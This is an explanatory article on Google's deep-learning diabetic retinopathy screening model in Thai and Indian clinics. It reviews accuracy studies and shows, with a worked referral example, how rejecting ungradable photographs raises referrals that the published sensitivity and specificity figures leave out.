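MIT Technology Review attributes the rejections to a model trained on high-quality images and designed to reject poor ones, though the training images varied in quality. Gulshan and colleagues assessed the quality of 69,598 of their development photographs and found that only 75% were fully gradable. They also trained the network to recognise whether a photograph was gradable, so how many photographs the software rejects depends partly on where the developers set the cut-off.

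Beede's team responded by having eye specialists review each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's records and decide whether the patient needed to travel. This avoided some unnecessary journeys without changing the model.

### The Thai screening study

The accuracy study that ran alongside this fieldwork, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), included 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It excluded people already diagnosed with sight-threatening disease and people with earlier retinal surgery or laser treatment. The model gave its result during the visit, and a regional retina specialist checked every photograph as a precaution.

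The model's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists, when both were measured against a reference standard set by retina specialists. Specificity was about 95% for both. This is a strong result because the regional specialists have much more training than the programme's usual graders.

The predictive values are harder to interpret. Given the reported sensitivity and specificity, a positive predictive value of 79.2% implies that about 16% of the scored patients had sight-threatening disease. At that prevalence, about 98% of negative results should have been correct, but the study reports a negative predictive value of 95.5%. The figures may come from different groups of patients.

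The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for retinopathy, macular edema, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. Because this total includes all four reasons, it is a better measure of eye doctors' workload than the accuracy figures are.

Yuan and Lee (2022), commenting on the study in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven". For example, nobody had shown that immediate results make patients more likely to attend a referral. Yuan and Lee also point out that better screening achieves little if the local health system has no specialists to treat the people it finds. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* reports that low-income countries have about 3.7 ophthalmologists per million people, compared with 76.2 in high-income countries.

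### After 600,000 patients in India

Google and its sister company Verily deployed the model in India as ARDA, short for automated retinal disease assessment. Aravind used it to screen more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues checked its results on 4,537 patients seen at 45 sites from January 2019 to July 2023. They drew random samples about every three months and used one photograph per patient. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph.

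For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the model's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. It graded four of the 146 cases as moderate, but moderate disease also led to referral, so the study reports that the model missed none of these patients. With so few cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. Among patients with any sight-threatening disease, 3.7% would have gone without a referral.

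The study included only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, and it calculated these accuracy figures only on photographs they could grade. Aravind had also supplied training photographs, so the study tested long-term use in a familiar hospital group rather than transfer to a new one.

The model classed 947 photographs (20.9%) as ungradable, compared with 596 (13.1%) for the ophthalmologists. At least 351 patients therefore had a photograph that the ophthalmologists could read and the model rejected. This happened even though staff could take up to three photographs of each eye, and used drops to widen the pupil if all three failed. Photographs were ungradable more often in people over 60 (32.5%) than in younger people (14.9%). Cataracts and pupils that don't widen fully may explain some of the difference.

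Ungradable photographs made up an estimated 45% to 58% of those that would lead to a referral, though the study doesn't report this share. There were 947 ungradable photographs, and the model graded 674 photographs as moderate or worse and found macular edema in 463. The estimate is a range because the study doesn't give the overlap between the last two groups, which is probably large. The share of patients referred because of an ungradable photograph could be higher, because one ungradable eye was enough for a referral.

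Brant and colleagues explain that the developers set a strict quality cut-off so that the model would grade only better photographs. This helps its diagnostic accuracy but increases referrals. They add that each institution could in principle choose a different cut-off.

### What the accuracy figure leaves out

To see how large this effect can be, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and refers all 200 whose photographs are ungradable. Suppose also that 5% of patients in both groups have the disease, and that the model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the other 800.

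| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradable, referred | 36 | 38 | 74 |
| Gradable, cleared | 4 | 722 | 726 |
| Ungradable, referred | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The clinic refers 274 patients, 200 of them (73%) because their photographs are ungradable. In a study that excludes these 200 patients, specificity would be 95%, and 49% of referred patients would have the disease. Across all 1,000 patients, only 722 of the 950 healthy ones avoid a referral, a specificity of 76%, and 17% of referred patients have the disease.

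Sensitivity can mislead in the other direction. If we count every referral as a detection, it rises to 46 of 50, or 92%. But if all the referred patients make the second journey except the 200 with ungradable photographs, the service finds only 36 of the 50, or 72%. The published sensitivity would be 90% in either case.

Having specialists review the rejected photographs would reduce referrals. In the Indian study, ophthalmologists could read at least 37% of the photographs that the model rejected. At that rate, they could read 74 of the 200 rejected here. If they graded those 74 correctly, they would refer about four of the patients, and total referrals would fall from 274 to about 204. The specialists would review 200 photographs instead of the 1,000 they would have to review without the model.

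### Did the model hold up?

The table puts the tests in one place. Where a study tested two versions of the model, it gives the first.

| Test | Disease counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulshan and colleagues, US photographs | Referable | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Gulshan and colleagues, French photographs | Referable | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Rajan and colleagues, two Indian hospitals | Moderate or worse | 88.9%, 92.1% | 92.2%, 95.2% |
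| Stored Thai photographs, 2019 | Moderate or worse | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, Thai clinics | Sight-threatening | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Brant and colleagues, Indian sites | Sight-threatening | 95.9% | 94.9% |

On this evidence, the model's accuracy largely held, with sensitivity near or above 90% across different countries, cameras and clinics. The rows don't all measure the same thing, so small differences between them mean little.

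The best comparison between stored photographs and live use comes from Thailand. Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, tested the model on stored photographs from two rounds of screening. Brant and colleagues list its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease as 95.0% in the first round and 90.1% in the second, with a specificity of about 98% in both. In the live study, sensitivity was within that range, but specificity was 95.4%, so the false-alarm rate was roughly double. The patients and cameras also differed, so the increase can't be attributed to live use alone.

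Other retinal models have lost much more accuracy. The weakest of the seven algorithms tested on US veterans missed about half of the cases. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a Zeiss product, developed on photographs of dilated eyes, on 11,199 people in 20 regions of India. Field workers went door to door with handheld cameras and did not dilate the pupils. The product correctly classified only 63% of eyes with referable disease, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged as referable had referable disease. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* reports a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96% for a model trained on this kind of photograph, though in an internal test.

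The argument that the service fell short is based on the patients whom the accuracy figures leave out. More than a fifth of photographs produced no reading, both in the Thai clinics and years later in India. These patients did not get the promised result within minutes, and some faced a trip that the old system might have spared them.

Ophthalmologists couldn't read 13.1% of the Indian photographs either, so not every ungradable photograph reflects a fault in the model. Under the old Thai system, graders missed about a quarter of referable disease, and patients could wait weeks for an answer. The model may well have improved care overall, even with the extra referrals.

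Both readings are correct, but they apply to different patients. A hospital can expect this model to grade good photographs accurately, but the accuracy figures don't show how many patients will need a second appointment. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review, cites the Thai study as evidence that the model can match retina specialists, which is true for the photographs the model graded.

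To find out whether patients are better off, researchers would need to count how many referred patients reach a specialist, how many are treated and how many keep their sight, and compare the results with the old system. None of the accuracy studies in the table was designed to do this. Thailand's health ministry has since registered a study of wider use, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, which includes screening both by AI and by healthcare staff.
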